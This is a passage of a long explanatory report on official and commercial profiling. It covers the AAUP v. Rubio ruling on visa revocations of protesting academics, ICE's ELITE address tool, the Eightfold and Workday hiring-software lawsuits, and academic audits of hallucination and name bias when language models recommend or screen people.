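In March 2025, officials at the US Department of Homeland Security began searching a public list of more than 5,000 names for foreign students and professors who had joined protests about the war in Gaza, so that the State Department could cancel their right to stay.

What happened next is unusually well documented because the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) and the Middle East Studies Association (MESA) sued. Their case, *AAUP v. Rubio*, named after Secretary of State Marco Rubio, went to trial for nine days in July 2025. According to *Landmark Trial Ends With Court’s Ruling to Come*, a release by the Knight Institute, the free speech group that represented the associations, nobody outside the government had seen the dossiers until the lawyers showed them in court.

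### From a website to an arrest

Most of the names came from Canary Mission, an anonymous pro-Israel website that profiles people it accuses of promoting hatred of the United States, Israel and Jews. Peter Hatch, who ran the intelligence office at Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), a branch of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), testified that at least three quarters of the leads came from the site, according to AAUP's *Plaintiffs’ Proposed Findings of Fact and Requested Rulings of Law* (2025). He had not heard of it before that March. He didn't know who ran it or how it chose people, and he couldn't remember who had told him to use it. Other names came from HSI's leaders and from Betar, another pro-Israel group.

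Hatch's ordinary units couldn't handle 5,000 names, so he formed a "Tiger Team" with analysts from counterterrorism, counterintelligence and other work. Reader Supported News' *Judge Limits Government Actions Against Students, Scholars in Free Speech Case* puts the team at about ten analysts, out of roughly 1,000 in his office. He testified that his superiors would not have let him take six months with about five people. Five people work about 5,200 hours in six months, so he apparently expected each name to take about an hour.

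To save time, Hatch also dropped his office's usual practice of writing a report on everyone it looked at. The team skipped US citizens, people who were neither students nor faculty, people it could not identify with confidence, and people with no link to a protest. *Findings of Fact and Rulings of Law* (Young, 2025), the Boston federal judge's decision in the case, puts the total at 100 to 200 reports, covering less than 5 percent of the names. AAUP says that Hatch alone read about 200. Many people had no report written on them because there were too few analysts. At the December experiment's price of about $100 a dossier, an AI agent could have written one on each of the 5,000 people for about $500,000.

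The reports contained facts and other people's accusations, but no judgement by the analysts. If Canary Mission claimed that a student had written an antisemitic article, an analyst checked whether the student had written it, but not whether it was antisemitic. The Hoya's *DHS Targeted Khan Suri for Academic Speech, Lawyers Allege* describes the report on Badar Khan Suri, a researcher at Georgetown University. The report included a course listing, his university web page, descriptions of his research, and claims by third parties that he spread "Hamas propaganda". Young found that in at least one case, much of the corroboration for a Canary Mission entry came from Canary Mission's own article.

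Leaving the judgement to others would have been reasonable, but no one later made it. The reports went to another HSI division, which wrote to the State Department asking it to act. John Armstrong, the senior consular official there, could cancel a visa himself, but for permanent residents (green card holders) he made a recommendation to Rubio. Young called this review "essentially frictionless", because officials approved almost every name that reached them. The trial examined five cases closely.

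| Person | Status | Main material in the report | What followed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahmoud Khalil | Permanent resident | News articles, posts and a Canary Mission article about protests at Columbia University | Arrest on 8 March, detention until June |
| Yunseo Chung | Permanent resident | Charges such as trespass from a protest at Barnard College | A court order prevented her arrest |
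| Badar Khan Suri | Exchange visa | Posts, accusations by others, and his marriage to the daughter of a senior Hamas figure | Arrest on 17 March, bail in May |
| Rümeysa Öztürk | Student visa | An opinion piece and a Canary Mission profile | Arrest on 25 March, release in May |
| Mohsen Mahdawi | Permanent resident | News articles and posts about protests at Columbia | Arrest on 14 April after his citizenship test, bail that month |

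Öztürk's case shows that a file could contain little and still lead to a visa being revoked. She had co-written a piece in Tufts University's student newspaper urging the university to sell its investments in companies with ties to Israel. The piece said that a graduate group supported the same demand as several other groups, one of which Tufts had since suspended. HSI treated this as an association that might indicate support for terrorism. Stuart Wilson, a State Department official, noted in a memo that HSI had produced no evidence of antisemitic activity or statements supporting terrorists. He added that Armstrong could still revoke the visa at his discretion, and Armstrong did so the same day.

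Claims could also become exaggerated as they reached more senior officials. HSI's letter about Khalil placed him at a protest where other people had handed out Hamas flyers. Four days later, the White House press secretary said that he had distributed such flyers himself, though there was no evidence that he had.

The five cases are a small part of what the government did. In late March, Rubio said the State Department had revoked 300 or more visas. Most of the revocations were connected to the protests, according to AAUP. The trial did not establish how officials had found all the people whose visas were revoked.

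### People who stopped speaking

In law, a chilling effect is when people hold back from lawful speech because they fear the consequences. None of the five was a plaintiff, so the associations had to prove a chilling effect to be allowed to sue.

Three professors with green cards gave the most detailed evidence. Nadje Al-Ali of Brown University stopped signing open letters and going to protests, dropped an article about Hamas and Israel, and turned down a public leadership role. Megan Hyska of Northwestern University drafted an opinion piece after Öztürk's arrest but decided not to publish it. Bernhard Nickel of Harvard University gave up protests and public letters, and cancelled a trip abroad to see his terminally ill brother. The AAUP's general counsel testified that formerly active foreign members now stayed away from meetings or joined with their cameras off. MESA received markedly fewer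 submissions for its annual conference.

The government's lawyer suggested that these fears were self-imposed and quoted Kierkegaard on anxiety as "the dizziness of freedom". Young replied that it was an odd kind of freedom if it kept people from visiting dying relatives. He conceded that nobody could say whether these professors would be on the lists, but he thought it reasonable to fear that any article they published might put them there.

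The testimony is good evidence that some people fell silent, because the witnesses named particular articles and trips and answered questions under oath. It is little help in estimating how many others did, because all three witnesses belonged to an organization that was suing and no student visa holder testified. The witnesses attributed their silence mainly to the arrests and to officials' threats, so the trial did not test whether people would speak less if they knew only that someone was keeping a file on them.

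### The ruling and the appeals

Young ruled for the associations on 30 September 2025. He found by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the case required, that Rubio and Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem had set out to chill lawful speech. He partly accepted the government's denial that it had an "ideological deportation policy", because he found no plan to deport every foreigner with pro-Palestinian views. He concluded that the secretaries picked a few people and made their deportation public to frighten the rest.

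Young held that foreigners lawfully in the country have the same protection for political speech as citizens. He then found viewpoint discrimination, meaning that officials had punished one side of a debate for its opinions. Because the policy was unwritten, he required proof that they had done so on purpose, and he found it in their public statements, their use of anonymous lists of protesters, and their new use of an old law. That law makes a foreigner deportable if the Secretary of State reasonably believes that the person's presence could seriously harm foreign policy. In Khalil's case, the government had identified only four earlier uses of the law, none of them over speech inside the United States. Young also held that the departments had broken administrative law by abandoning, without explanation, a 2021 rule against considering protected speech in immigration enforcement.

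Young ruled against the associations on one claim. He found that officials' public threats were not a separate violation, because the threats were aimed at foreigners in general and not at the associations' members.

Rubio argues that nobody has a right to a visa, and that if the government would have refused someone a visa for supporting Hamas, it can send that person home when it learns of the support later. Hatch defended the investigation. He testified that investigators dropped most leads and followed a procedure in place since at least 2019, according to First Amendment Watch. The report format was old, but Hatch also said he could not recall any earlier request to review protest activity.

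Rubio's argument is the more serious one for the appeal. In *Harisiades v. Shaughnessy* (1952) the Supreme Court let the government deport former members of the Communist Party, and it has never expressly overruled that decision. Young distinguished the case because Congress had made findings about a particular organization that sought violent revolution, whereas here officials had acted against individuals for protests and articles. The distinction is persuasive on Öztürk's facts. Young's finding about intent is more open to challenge where it relies on the government's silence. Officials had claimed privilege over White House meetings about the protesters. Young said he drew no inference from the claim itself, but he inferred, partly because nobody had explained the manner of the arrests, that officials wanted to frighten people.

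On 22 January 2026 Young declared the policy unconstitutional and set it aside. He had declined to issue a broad injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Noem, Rubio Slammed for ‘Breathtaking’ Free Speech Plot*. Instead he ruled that if the government worsened the immigration status of anyone who had belonged to either association during the case, courts would presume retaliation unless the government proved otherwise by clear and convincing evidence. An appeals court has suspended that presumption. Both sides have appealed, and Knight Institute's *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio* listed the case in late November as waiting for a hearing date.

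### Catch and Revoke and the unproven role of AI

On 6 March 2025, the day HSI completed its reports on Khalil and Chung, the news site Axios described a State Department program called "Catch and Revoke". It reported that the department would use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders and cancel the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas. Many later accounts of the arrests assumed that officials had found the students this way.

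Official documents confirm part of the story. A cable dated 28 February 2025, with "Catch and Revoke" in its title, told consular officers to monitor visa holders through law enforcement systems and generally to revoke the visa of anyone who misused it. A second cable, in March, required them to screen social media. In April, Rubio publicly called Catch and Revoke a "one-strike policy". As Young and AAUP describe them, none of these documents mentions an AI system that reads students' posts.

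Three labor unions, the United Auto Workers, the Communications Workers of America and the American Federation of Teachers, sued over the monitoring in October 2025. They allege that the government uses AI and other automated tools to search for opinions it disfavors. The complaint does not establish which tools officials used or whom the tools picked out.

The role of AI in the five cases is unproven, and the trial record explains the cases without it. A person told Hatch to use the website, analysts wrote the reports, and named officials signed the letters and decisions. Young's findings of fact attribute none of this work to AI. AI could still have been used in the hundreds of other revocations. It may also have helped activists identify protesters before any official saw a list. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that an engineer had built a face recognition tool to identify masked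 protesters, but Young's findings do not connect it with any of the five cases.

The main fault was that the analysts' instructions did not require them to decide whether Canary Mission's accusations were fair. An AI agent with the same instructions would also have passed the accusations on.

### A map of addresses at ICE

There is stronger evidence that ICE uses AI to find people it already wants to deport. In January 2026 the news site 404 Media published details from the user guide to ELITE, a tool that the software company Palantir built for the agency. ELITE shows possible targets on a map, provides a dossier on each, and gives a "confidence score" for the person's current address. The score depends on where the address came from and how recent it is.

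ELITE relies on government and purchased records, unlike the open-web agents in the December experiment and Clearview's InquiryIQ prototype. Its sources include the federal health department, the immigration service and CLEAR, a commercial database of personal records. A person who stays off social media can still appear on the map because she once gave her address to a public health programme. Homeland Security's inventory of AI uses, also published in January, describes a narrower role for AI in ELITE, extracting addresses from documents such as rap sheets and warrants, so the confidence score may be calculated without AI.

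Officers who rely on the score can still go to the wrong home. If a score of 90 meant that an address was right nine times out of ten, officers who visited 100 such addresses would go to the wrong home about ten times. Nobody outside the government knows whether the scores are that reliable. An ICE officer testified in an Oregon case that officers also use the map to choose where to go, preferring areas with many possible targets over a single house with a low score. The scores can therefore affect people who have no file but live or work near people who do.

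ICE has also looked at combining such records with the open web. In October 2025 WIRED reported on planning documents for a team of nearly 30 contractors who would search social media around the clock and turn posts and photographs into leads. ICE asked interested companies how they would use AI in this work. The documents describe what the agency wanted to buy, but they are not evidence that it has such a system.

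## Scores for job applicants: the Eightfold and Workday lawsuits

Employers use scores too, often to decide which applications anyone will read. In December 2025 Erin Kistler, who has about 19 years' experience in product and project management, applied for two jobs at PayPal and got no interview for either. The application page's web address included the name of Eightfold AI, a company that scores applicants for more than a hundred employers. Sruti Bhaumik had applied to Microsoft in July 2025 for a job in responsible AI and received an automated rejection two days later. The two women sued Eightfold in a California court on 20 January 2026.

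In *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc. Complaint* (2026), the plaintiffs' lawyers argue that Eightfold secretly writes reports on job applicants. They say this breaks the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), a 1970 federal law on reports used for credit, jobs and similar decisions, as well as a related California law. They do not accuse Eightfold of discrimination. If they are right, the FCRA would also cover many companies that sell dossiers written by agents.

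### From a résumé to a score between 0 and 5

The lawyers say that Eightfold supplements what an applicant submits with public material about her career (such as blogs, publications and conference appearances), data on comparable employees at other companies, and inferences about her personality and future. Eightfold's privacy policy supports part of this list. It mentions LinkedIn, GitHub and the programmers' question site Stack Overflow as sources, and inferences about an applicant's "attitudes, intelligence, abilities, and aptitudes". The lawyers also allege that Eightfold collected the two women's social media profiles, location data and device activity, but only "upon information and belief", a phrase plaintiffs use for what they suspect but can't yet prove.

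An Eightfold engineer has described the scoring in a post that the *Kistler* complaint quotes. A language model first compares the résumé and the job description by meaning, so a machine learning engineer at a payments company is rated as similar to a data scientist at an insurer. The software then calculates more specific features, including how far the applicant's skills overlap with those required, which job titles she is likely to hold in future, how much her past employers resemble this one, and how closely she matches people who have done the job well. Finally, the software combines the features into a "Match Score" from 0 to 5, in half-point steps. It bases the combination on tens of millions of past pairings of a candidate and a position.

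Eightfold says the score ranks candidates by "likelihood of success", but its marketing describes the known outcomes in its data as interviews, offers and hires. A model trained on those outcomes learns mainly whom recruiters chose, which is an imperfect guide to who would have done the job well. The scale also has only eleven possible values, so if 1,100 applicants were spread evenly over it, an extra half point would move someone past about 100 others.

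Kistler and Bhaumik say they never saw the outside data or the resulting report. Nobody gave them a separate notice that a third party would report on them, or a chance to correct mistakes before the employers turned them down. They don't know what scores they got, so they can't show that a low score kept them from getting an interview.

Eightfold denies the allegations. The National Law Review quotes the company's statement that its platform "operates on data intentionally shared by candidates or provided by our customers", and Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* quotes the company as saying it does "not scrape social media and the like". Both sides could be partly right. Someone who fills in a LinkedIn profile has shared it intentionally, but not necessarily with PayPal for this vacancy, and Nissenbaum would consider PayPal a new recipient of the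 information.

The case has since moved to a federal court in San Francisco (Akin Gump, *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use*, 2026). In April, Eightfold asked the court to dismiss it, arguing that the FCRA does not cover software that analyses what people provide for an employer's internal use (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). As of October, the question was still open (Mills, *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, 2026).

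### When a dossier becomes a consumer report

The FCRA depends on two definitions that refer to each other. A consumer report is a communication by a consumer reporting agency that bears on someone's credit, character, general reputation, personal characteristics or mode of living. It must also be used, expected to be used or collected to help decide whether that person is eligible for credit, insurance, a job or a few other things. A consumer reporting agency is anyone who regularly assembles or evaluates information on people, for money or as a nonprofit cooperative, to supply consumer reports to third parties.

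The Fair Credit Reporting Act has always covered more than debts. Senator William Proxmire, who introduced it, described a company with files on 45 million people that recorded drinking, marital quarrels and adultery, mostly from conversations with neighbours. An AI agent's dossier on a teacher resembles those files more than it resembles a modern credit score.

| Part of the definitions | A vendor sells the employer a dossier | The employer runs its own agent |
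|---|---|---|
| Bears on character, reputation, personal characteristics or mode of living | Almost certainly | Almost certainly |
| Someone uses it, or expects to, in a hiring decision | Yes, if the vendor markets it for hiring | Yes |
| Someone regularly assembles or evaluates the information for money | Yes, the vendor | The employer does the work, but nobody pays it for a report |
| The purpose is to supply third parties | Yes | No |

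The vendor in the middle column would find it hard to avoid the FCRA. In 2012 the people-search company Spokeo paid $800,000 to settle federal charges that it had marketed profiles to recruiters without following that law. Spokeo's terms already said that it was not a consumer reporting agency, but the regulator looked at how customers used the profiles.

The FCRA probably doesn't cover the employer in the last column. A manager who looks up candidates for her own vacancy doesn't supply the information to anyone else, and using an agent to do the same work faster doesn't change that. An employer therefore has legal duties when it buys a dossier on a candidate, but none under the FCRA when it makes the same dossier itself. This gap matters more now that agents can quickly do work that used to take days.

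*AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports*, a law firm's bulletin, discusses another possible defense, the FCRA's exemption for information about dealings between the person and whoever makes the report. That would protect a former employer who describes how Laura Brandt worked, but not an agent that found her race times on a running club's website.

Most employers will probably do something in between, subscribing to a vendor's agent and typing in the names themselves. Eightfold says it is this kind of vendor, since employers build its software into their own systems. A 2019 decision by the federal appeals court for California and neighbouring states supports that argument. Fannie Mae, which buys mortgages from lenders, had licensed them software for checking whether a loan qualified, and the software had wrongly reported a foreclosure. The court held that Fannie Mae was not a consumer reporting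 agency because it had only supplied a tool, which the lenders used to assemble the information.

However, that software worked from credit reports that the lenders had ordered. A web agent chooses its own sources, and the more it gathers from outside the employer's files, the less it resembles a tool that the employer operates. The plaintiffs also say that Eightfold keeps applicants' data and can use it to evaluate other people for other employers. If they can prove this, the comparison with Fannie Mae looks weak. Eightfold has a good chance of winning if it shows that the score uses only the résumé and the employer's own records.

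### Guidance that lasted seven months

In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, one of the agencies that enforce the FCRA, published guidance on "background dossiers" and "algorithmic scores" for workers. The guidance predates the *Kistler* lawsuit and supports the plaintiffs' position on this question. According to the passages in the *Kistler* complaint, a company could be assembling or evaluating information if it collected people's data to train a scoring algorithm. So could a developer that drew on public sources or on data from its other customers.

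On 12 May 2025, under new leadership, the bureau withdrew the guidance together with 66 other documents. It gave only general reasons for the whole batch, including the burden on companies. The withdrawal did not change the FCRA. Guidance only interprets a statute, so a judge can still adopt the same reading.

The withdrawal may have more effect on how much Eightfold might owe. The FCRA provides damages of $100 to $1,000 per person without proof of loss, but only for wilful violations, and the Supreme Court held in 2007 that a company does not act wilfully if it follows a reasonable but mistaken reading of the law. The plaintiffs' lawyers cite the guidance to argue that Eightfold must have known its duties. But the applications they date to a particular month were made in July and December 2025, when the guidance was no longer in force. Eightfold could therefore owe most applicants nothing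 even if the court rejects its reading of the law.

The complaint mentions a more generous minimum under the California law, $10,000 for each person. The statute excludes class actions from that minimum, so it would help Kistler and Bhaumik only if they sued for themselves.

### What a vendor and an employer would owe the applicant

Suppose Laura Brandt lived in Sacramento and the school wanted to buy a dossier on her that counted as a consumer report. The school would first have to tell her, in a document that contained nothing else, and get her written permission. Before rejecting her because of the dossier, it would have to send her a copy and a summary of her rights. The vendor could release the dossier only after the school certified that it would do all this.

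The vendor would also have to follow reasonable procedures to assure "maximum possible accuracy". Matching people by name alone can break this rule, though not every error does. In 2011 a car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez after his TransUnion credit report linked him to a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. TransUnion had compared only first and last names, and a jury found that this broke the rule. An agent would make the same mistake if it attributed the other Laura Brandt's bankruptcy to the chemistry teacher because they share a name.

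An agency also generally has to omit negative information more than seven years old, other than criminal convictions, so it would have to leave out the 2009 court order for unpaid rent. But this federal limit does not apply to jobs that pay $75,000 or more, and a deputy headship in California might well pay that much. When an agency reports a public record that could keep an applicant from getting a job, it has to notify her at the time or keep strict procedures to ensure the record is complete and up to date. A report of the order that omitted her payment would fail the second requirement.

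Laura could dispute anything false, and the vendor would usually have 30 days to investigate. This works well for a bankruptcy that belongs to someone else but badly for a score, because a prediction of 2.5 is neither true nor false when the software makes it. The FCRA also lets an agency withhold "risk scores or predictors" when someone asks for her file. The copy that an employer sends before a rejection may therefore be the applicant's only chance to see a match score, though that point has never been tested in a case like *Kistler*.

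### Disparate impact and the software vendor

Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, applied for more than a hundred jobs through software made by Workday, and every employer turned him down. He sued Workday for discrimination in February 2023. His main legal theory is disparate impact, which covers practices that are neutral on their face but harm one group more than others. Unlike in most discrimination suits, the plaintiff does not have to show that anyone meant to discriminate. The Supreme Court accepted the theory in a 1971 case about a power company that required a high school diploma for its better jobs. The requirement excluded far more Black workers than white ones, and the company could not show that the jobs needed it.

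A common rule of thumb compares the groups' pass rates. Suppose 500 applicants under 40 and 500 older ones apply, and the software passes 100 of the younger group and 60 of the older one. The older group's pass rate is 12 percent, which is 60 percent of the younger group's 20 percent. American regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 80 percent as a warning sign. The employer can still defend the practice as necessary for the job or, in an age case, as based on a reasonable factor other than age. A model that never receives anyone's age can still produce such a gap if it learns from past hiring in which recruiters passed over people with long careers.

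Discrimination law mostly binds employers, and Mobley does not claim that Workday was his employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let him proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, in the legal sense of someone who acts on another's behalf. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), she found it plausible that employers had delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. She refused to treat Workday as an employment agency because nothing suggested that it recruited people. One rejection helped Mobley's case because it came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, when a recruiter was unlikely to be reading résumés.

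This test would treat makers of AI agents differently depending on whether their products screen out candidates. A vendor whose product only collects facts about five candidates is hard to describe as a legal agent of the employer, because the recruiter still makes the choice. If the product drops three of the five before anyone looks, the vendor is doing part of the employer's job. Eightfold and Workday both say that they supply software and that employers make the decisions, so evidence that recruiters defer to the scores could hurt either company.

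### The June ruling on California law

By 2026 three more people had joined Mobley as named plaintiffs and added claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. On 22 June Lin refused to dismiss those claims. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, explains her reasoning. The plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs its screening from its California headquarters, so the conduct took place in the state wherever the applicant lived. Workday argued that it could be liable only if its customers were. Lin rejected this because, under California law, a company that screens applicants for an employer is responsible for its own part in the screening.

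She also let one plaintiff, Jill Hughes, pursue a disability claim. Hughes alleges that hiring software can pick up signs of ill health, such as medical leave or "patterns consistent with treatment and recovery", and mark people down for them. An agent could likewise mark Laura down for the gap in her race results without mentioning a transplant.

Workday won on two narrower points, according to Maatman and colleagues. Lin dismissed a claim of bias against Asian American applicants and struck out an argument that Workday was itself liable as an employer. She did so because the plaintiffs had added both without permission. She has not yet ruled on whether the software discriminated against anyone.

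### Can 15,000 applicants sue together?

On 16 May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which covers only people over 40 who sign up. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) calls the standard at that stage a "low bar". More than 15,000 people have joined. *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), from Dayton's BIN 1340, reports that in September 2026 the plaintiffs also asked for class actions over the other kinds of discrimination.

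Workday opposed both forms of group treatment on 10 November, in two filings that Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes. To belong to the age collective, someone must have been "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" by Workday's AI, and the company says "there is no evidence" that the overwhelming majority were. It also points out that the suit concerns three features, built by two companies, and that each employer chooses whether to switch them on. Of the employers named in the plaintiffs' declarations, only 112 had enabled any of the features, and nearly 500 had not.

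The plaintiffs have a serious problem proving which applicants the software scored. Under a plan filed in August 2025, an administrator was to check whether each person had applied to an employer that used the features. But an employer may use a feature for some vacancies and not others, so this check wouldn't show whether the software had scored a particular applicant. Nobody tells applicants when software has scored them, and employers and Workday hold whatever records exist. The applicants still have to prove their case, though it seems unfair to blame them for lacking records they never had access to.

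Workday also says that applicants report the same results, rejection or silence, from employers that used the features and employers that did not. This comparison is weak evidence because people who join a lawsuit about rejections have mostly been rejected everywhere, so their accounts are unlikely to reveal a difference. A better test would compare how older and younger applicants fared at the same employer before and after it switched a feature on. Neither side has supplied such a test. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data that the parties exchanged do not include it, and declined to give an opinion on causation.

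Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the collective, its members could still sue individually, but few would pay a lawyer and a statistician to find out why a single application failed.

The federal government has turned against disparate impact. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supported Mobley in 2024, but in April 2025 the president ordered agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. Mills reports that the Justice Department argued in June 2026 that the commission's guidelines conflict with the main federal law on job discrimination. Fourteen state attorneys general replied in September that the theory remains valid. Neither statement binds Lin, and private plaintiffs can still sue. Age claims carry an extra risk because two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that the age discrimination law's ban on disparate impact protects employees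 but not applicants.

Some states have moved in the other direction. Since 1 October 2026, an employer in Connecticut cannot defend itself against a discrimination claim by citing its use of automated hiring software, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). New York City has required annual bias audits of such software since 2023, but the audits cover race and sex, so they would not have detected the age gap that Mobley alleges.

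### What a wrongly ranked applicant could get

If the court accepts the plaintiffs' reading of the law in *Kistler*, the ruling would help most with factual errors. An applicant whom a vendor had confused with someone bankrupt who has the same name would learn of the report before the employer rejected her, and could have the error corrected. The National Law Review points out that she would not have to prove bias. But she would have no right to the job. Employers often wait only about five working days after sending the applicant a copy of the report, so the employer could lawfully hire somebody else while the vendor was still investigating.

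The move to federal court means the plaintiffs must also show a concrete injury. In 2021 the Supreme Court let only 1,853 of the 8,185 people in Ramirez's class claim damages for the false terrorist alerts, because TransUnion had sent only those people's reports to businesses. Eightfold's scores went to employers, but Kistler cannot yet name a false statement about her. A federal judge who finds no concrete injury will usually send the case back to state court. *California Courts of Appeal Split on Standing Requirement* (Fliegel and Simons, 2026) reports that one California appeals court has held that FCRA plaintiffs need no concrete injury in state court, while others disagree.

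*Mobley* could lead to changes in the software, and to back pay for people who can show that it kept them from getting a job. Federal law does not allow damages for distress in a disparate impact case, though California's law is broader. The suit offers little to someone who was confused with a stranger, unless such mistakes affect one group more than others. That may happen when software matches people by name, because many people in some ethnic groups share a few surnames.

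Neither theory covers an applicant who ranks low because there is little about her online, if her record is accurate and her group does as well as any other. Laura's rival with the leadership blog could outrank her for this reason. An American employer may generally use a poor criterion to choose people, as long as it does not disproportionately harm a legally protected group.

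## Tests of how language models rank people

Outsiders have seen few of the records that would show how Eightfold's or Workday's software treats applicants. But researchers can learn a good deal about how language models rank people by sending a model the same request many times, or by changing one detail, such as a name, to see whether the answer changes. The most thorough tests have asked models to recommend scientists, because anyone can check the recommendations against the scientists' publication records.

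### A month of asking for physicists

In *Whose Name Comes Up?*, Barolo, Valentin and colleagues (2025) gave 18 requests to six freely downloadable models three times a day for 31 days. Some requests were for the 5 or 100 most influential physicists, and others were for experts in a subfield, people active in a given decade, or early-career or senior researchers. The rest were for physicists whose careers resembled a named person's. The team checked the answers against American Physical Society records, which list about 468,000 authors.

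For most requests by influence, subfield or decade, more than 80 percent of the names the models gave belonged to real physicists. The models did worse on requests by career stage, and two of the six gave no usable answer to at least one of those requests.

| Model | Early-career names that were real | Early-career names with a career of the right length | Senior names that were real | Senior names with a career of the right length |
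|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 78% | 68% | 100% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 77% | 33% | 87% | 50% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 20% | 20% | 100% | 60% |
| Llama 3 70B | 10% | 0% | 92% | 63% |

Of the people Llama 3 8B named as early-career, 68 percent had published for ten years or less, but only 10 percent had first published within the past decade. Most of the others had apparently stopped publishing long ago, so the 68 percent figure overstates how well the model did.

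The models were even worse at supplying evidence. When the researchers asked for a paper by each expert, the best model gave a real author with a real paper in the right subfield 28 percent of the time for condensed matter, the largest subfield, and never for physics education, the smallest. Some models also answered nonsensical requests, naming physicists whose careers supposedly resembled that of the politician Kamala Harris.

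Barolo and colleagues measured stability by dividing the number of names two lists share by the number of distinct names across both. Two lists of five with three names in common score 3/7, or 0.43. Llama 3.1 70B averaged 0.30, even though the researchers had set it to avoid random variation. Mixtral scored 1.00 because it repeated its lists exactly. Its list of physics education experts stayed the same all month, but it included some names more than once, and only 32 percent of its entries were real physicists.

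### Who appears on the lists

Researchers based in the United States made up 30 percent of the physicists in the records and more than half of the recommendations for each type of request. All six models underrepresented people with Asian names and overrepresented people with white names. In a master's thesis on the same tests, Barolo reports that people with Asian names made up 42.3 percent of the physicists in the records but between 8.6 and 22.3 percent of the recommendations.

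The thesis also finds that men received 61 to 75 percent of the recommendations, against a baseline of 46 percent. That comparison probably exaggerates the bias, because the software could not assign a gender to many authors in the baseline, such as those listed by their initials, while famous physicists' full names are easier to classify. Physics is mostly male, so the baseline could not otherwise be that low.

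Whether the whole profession is a fair baseline depends on the request. A list of the five most influential physicists should contain unusually famous people. About half of the names from one model, Gemma 2, were Nobel laureates, but it gave usable answers to only three requests, two of which asked for influential people. The preference for established researchers is harder to defend when a user asks for beginners, and even then the recommended people ranked on average above about 60 percent of all physicists in number of publications.

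### Web search and longer lists

The follow-up by Espín-Noboa and Méndez (2026), also titled *Whose Name Comes Up?*, tested 22 models, most of them in December 2025 and January 2026. Depending on the model, 63 to 93 percent of the names belonged to real physicists. Stability ranged from 0.14 to 0.61, which means that two successive lists of ten would share between two and eight names.

The models met requests for early-career physicists 15 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for senior ones. The records stop in 2020, so the test counted anyone who first published in the society's journals after that as invented. This explains only part of the failure, because 73 percent of the names given for early-career requests matched a real physicist, and most of those physicists had careers longer than ten years.

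Espín-Noboa and Méndez also gave two Gemini models web search, which made them more like the agents that recruiters use. The names were at least as likely to be real as without search, but the lists became less varied in gender and ethnicity. The researchers suggest that the results of a model with search partly reflect who is visible online, and that senior people and those in richer countries tend to be more visible. Models invented more people when asked for only women or for equal numbers of men and women, while asking for only men made little difference.

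In a third audit in the series, *Whose Name Comes Up?*, Sánchez-Guzmán, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) went beyond physics to cover six disciplines, sending 928,800 requests to 43 models. Asking for ten people instead of one lowered the share who worked in the requested discipline by about 42 percentage points. Changing the request affected who appeared much more than switching models did. The user's stated country also mattered, but claiming to be a student or a recruiter, or writing in English, German or Spanish, made almost no difference.

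These audits mainly test what models recall about well-documented people. A recruiter's agent usually starts with a fixed set of candidates and reads about each one, so it has less opportunity to invent people. It can still favour candidates it finds more information about.

### The same résumé under different names

Résumé experiments resemble hiring more closely. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) used about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and invented four pairs of candidates for each. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a name common among Black Americans and the other a name common among white Americans. Each of 14 models read one profile at a time and answered yes or no on whether to offer the candidate a telephone interview.

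The oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo from 2023, answered yes for white names 2.12 percentage points more often. Of the 13 models from 2024 or later, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear difference. GPT-3.5 Turbo also favoured men by 1.92 points, while most later models favoured women, in one case by 5.8 points. GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap for race or gender.

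These averages don't show how often a name changed the decision. Llama 3.1 8B gave different answers to the two candidates in 3,643 of 24,024 pairs, or 15 percent. About 2,180 of those decisions favored the Black candidate and about 1,460 favored the white one. Most of the differences therefore cancelled out in the average, although individual candidates could still lose an interview because of their name.

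Earlier studies had found opposite biases. In 2024 Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan found that the models they tested usually favoured résumés with white-associated names. Karvonen and Marks (*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, 2025) found gaps favouring Black and female candidates once the requests included realistic details such as the company's name.

The studies disagree partly because they tested different kinds of software. Wilson and Caliskan used models that only measure how similar a résumé is to a job description. Such models can learn associations between names and jobs from their training text. Developers train chat models further, rewarding some answers over others and often discouraging stereotypes. Gao and colleagues suggest that this training overcorrected at first and later became more balanced. OpenAI's models fit that account, but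 the study includes only one model from 2023, and the researchers could not see how any company had trained its models.

The gap in acceptance rates between names also depends on how selective the employer is. If a name changes a candidate's score by half a point, it changes the outcome only for candidates within half a point of the cut-off. An employer that accepts nearly everyone will therefore see almost no gap. The same model may show a clear gap when the employer wants only the top tenth and many good candidates score close to the cut-off.

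An employer therefore can't rely on a published result for a different model or task. Gao and colleagues also didn't test the strongest current models. The newest model they tested dates from April 2026, and most of the recent models they chose from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were smaller or cheaper ones.

### Résumés written by the same model

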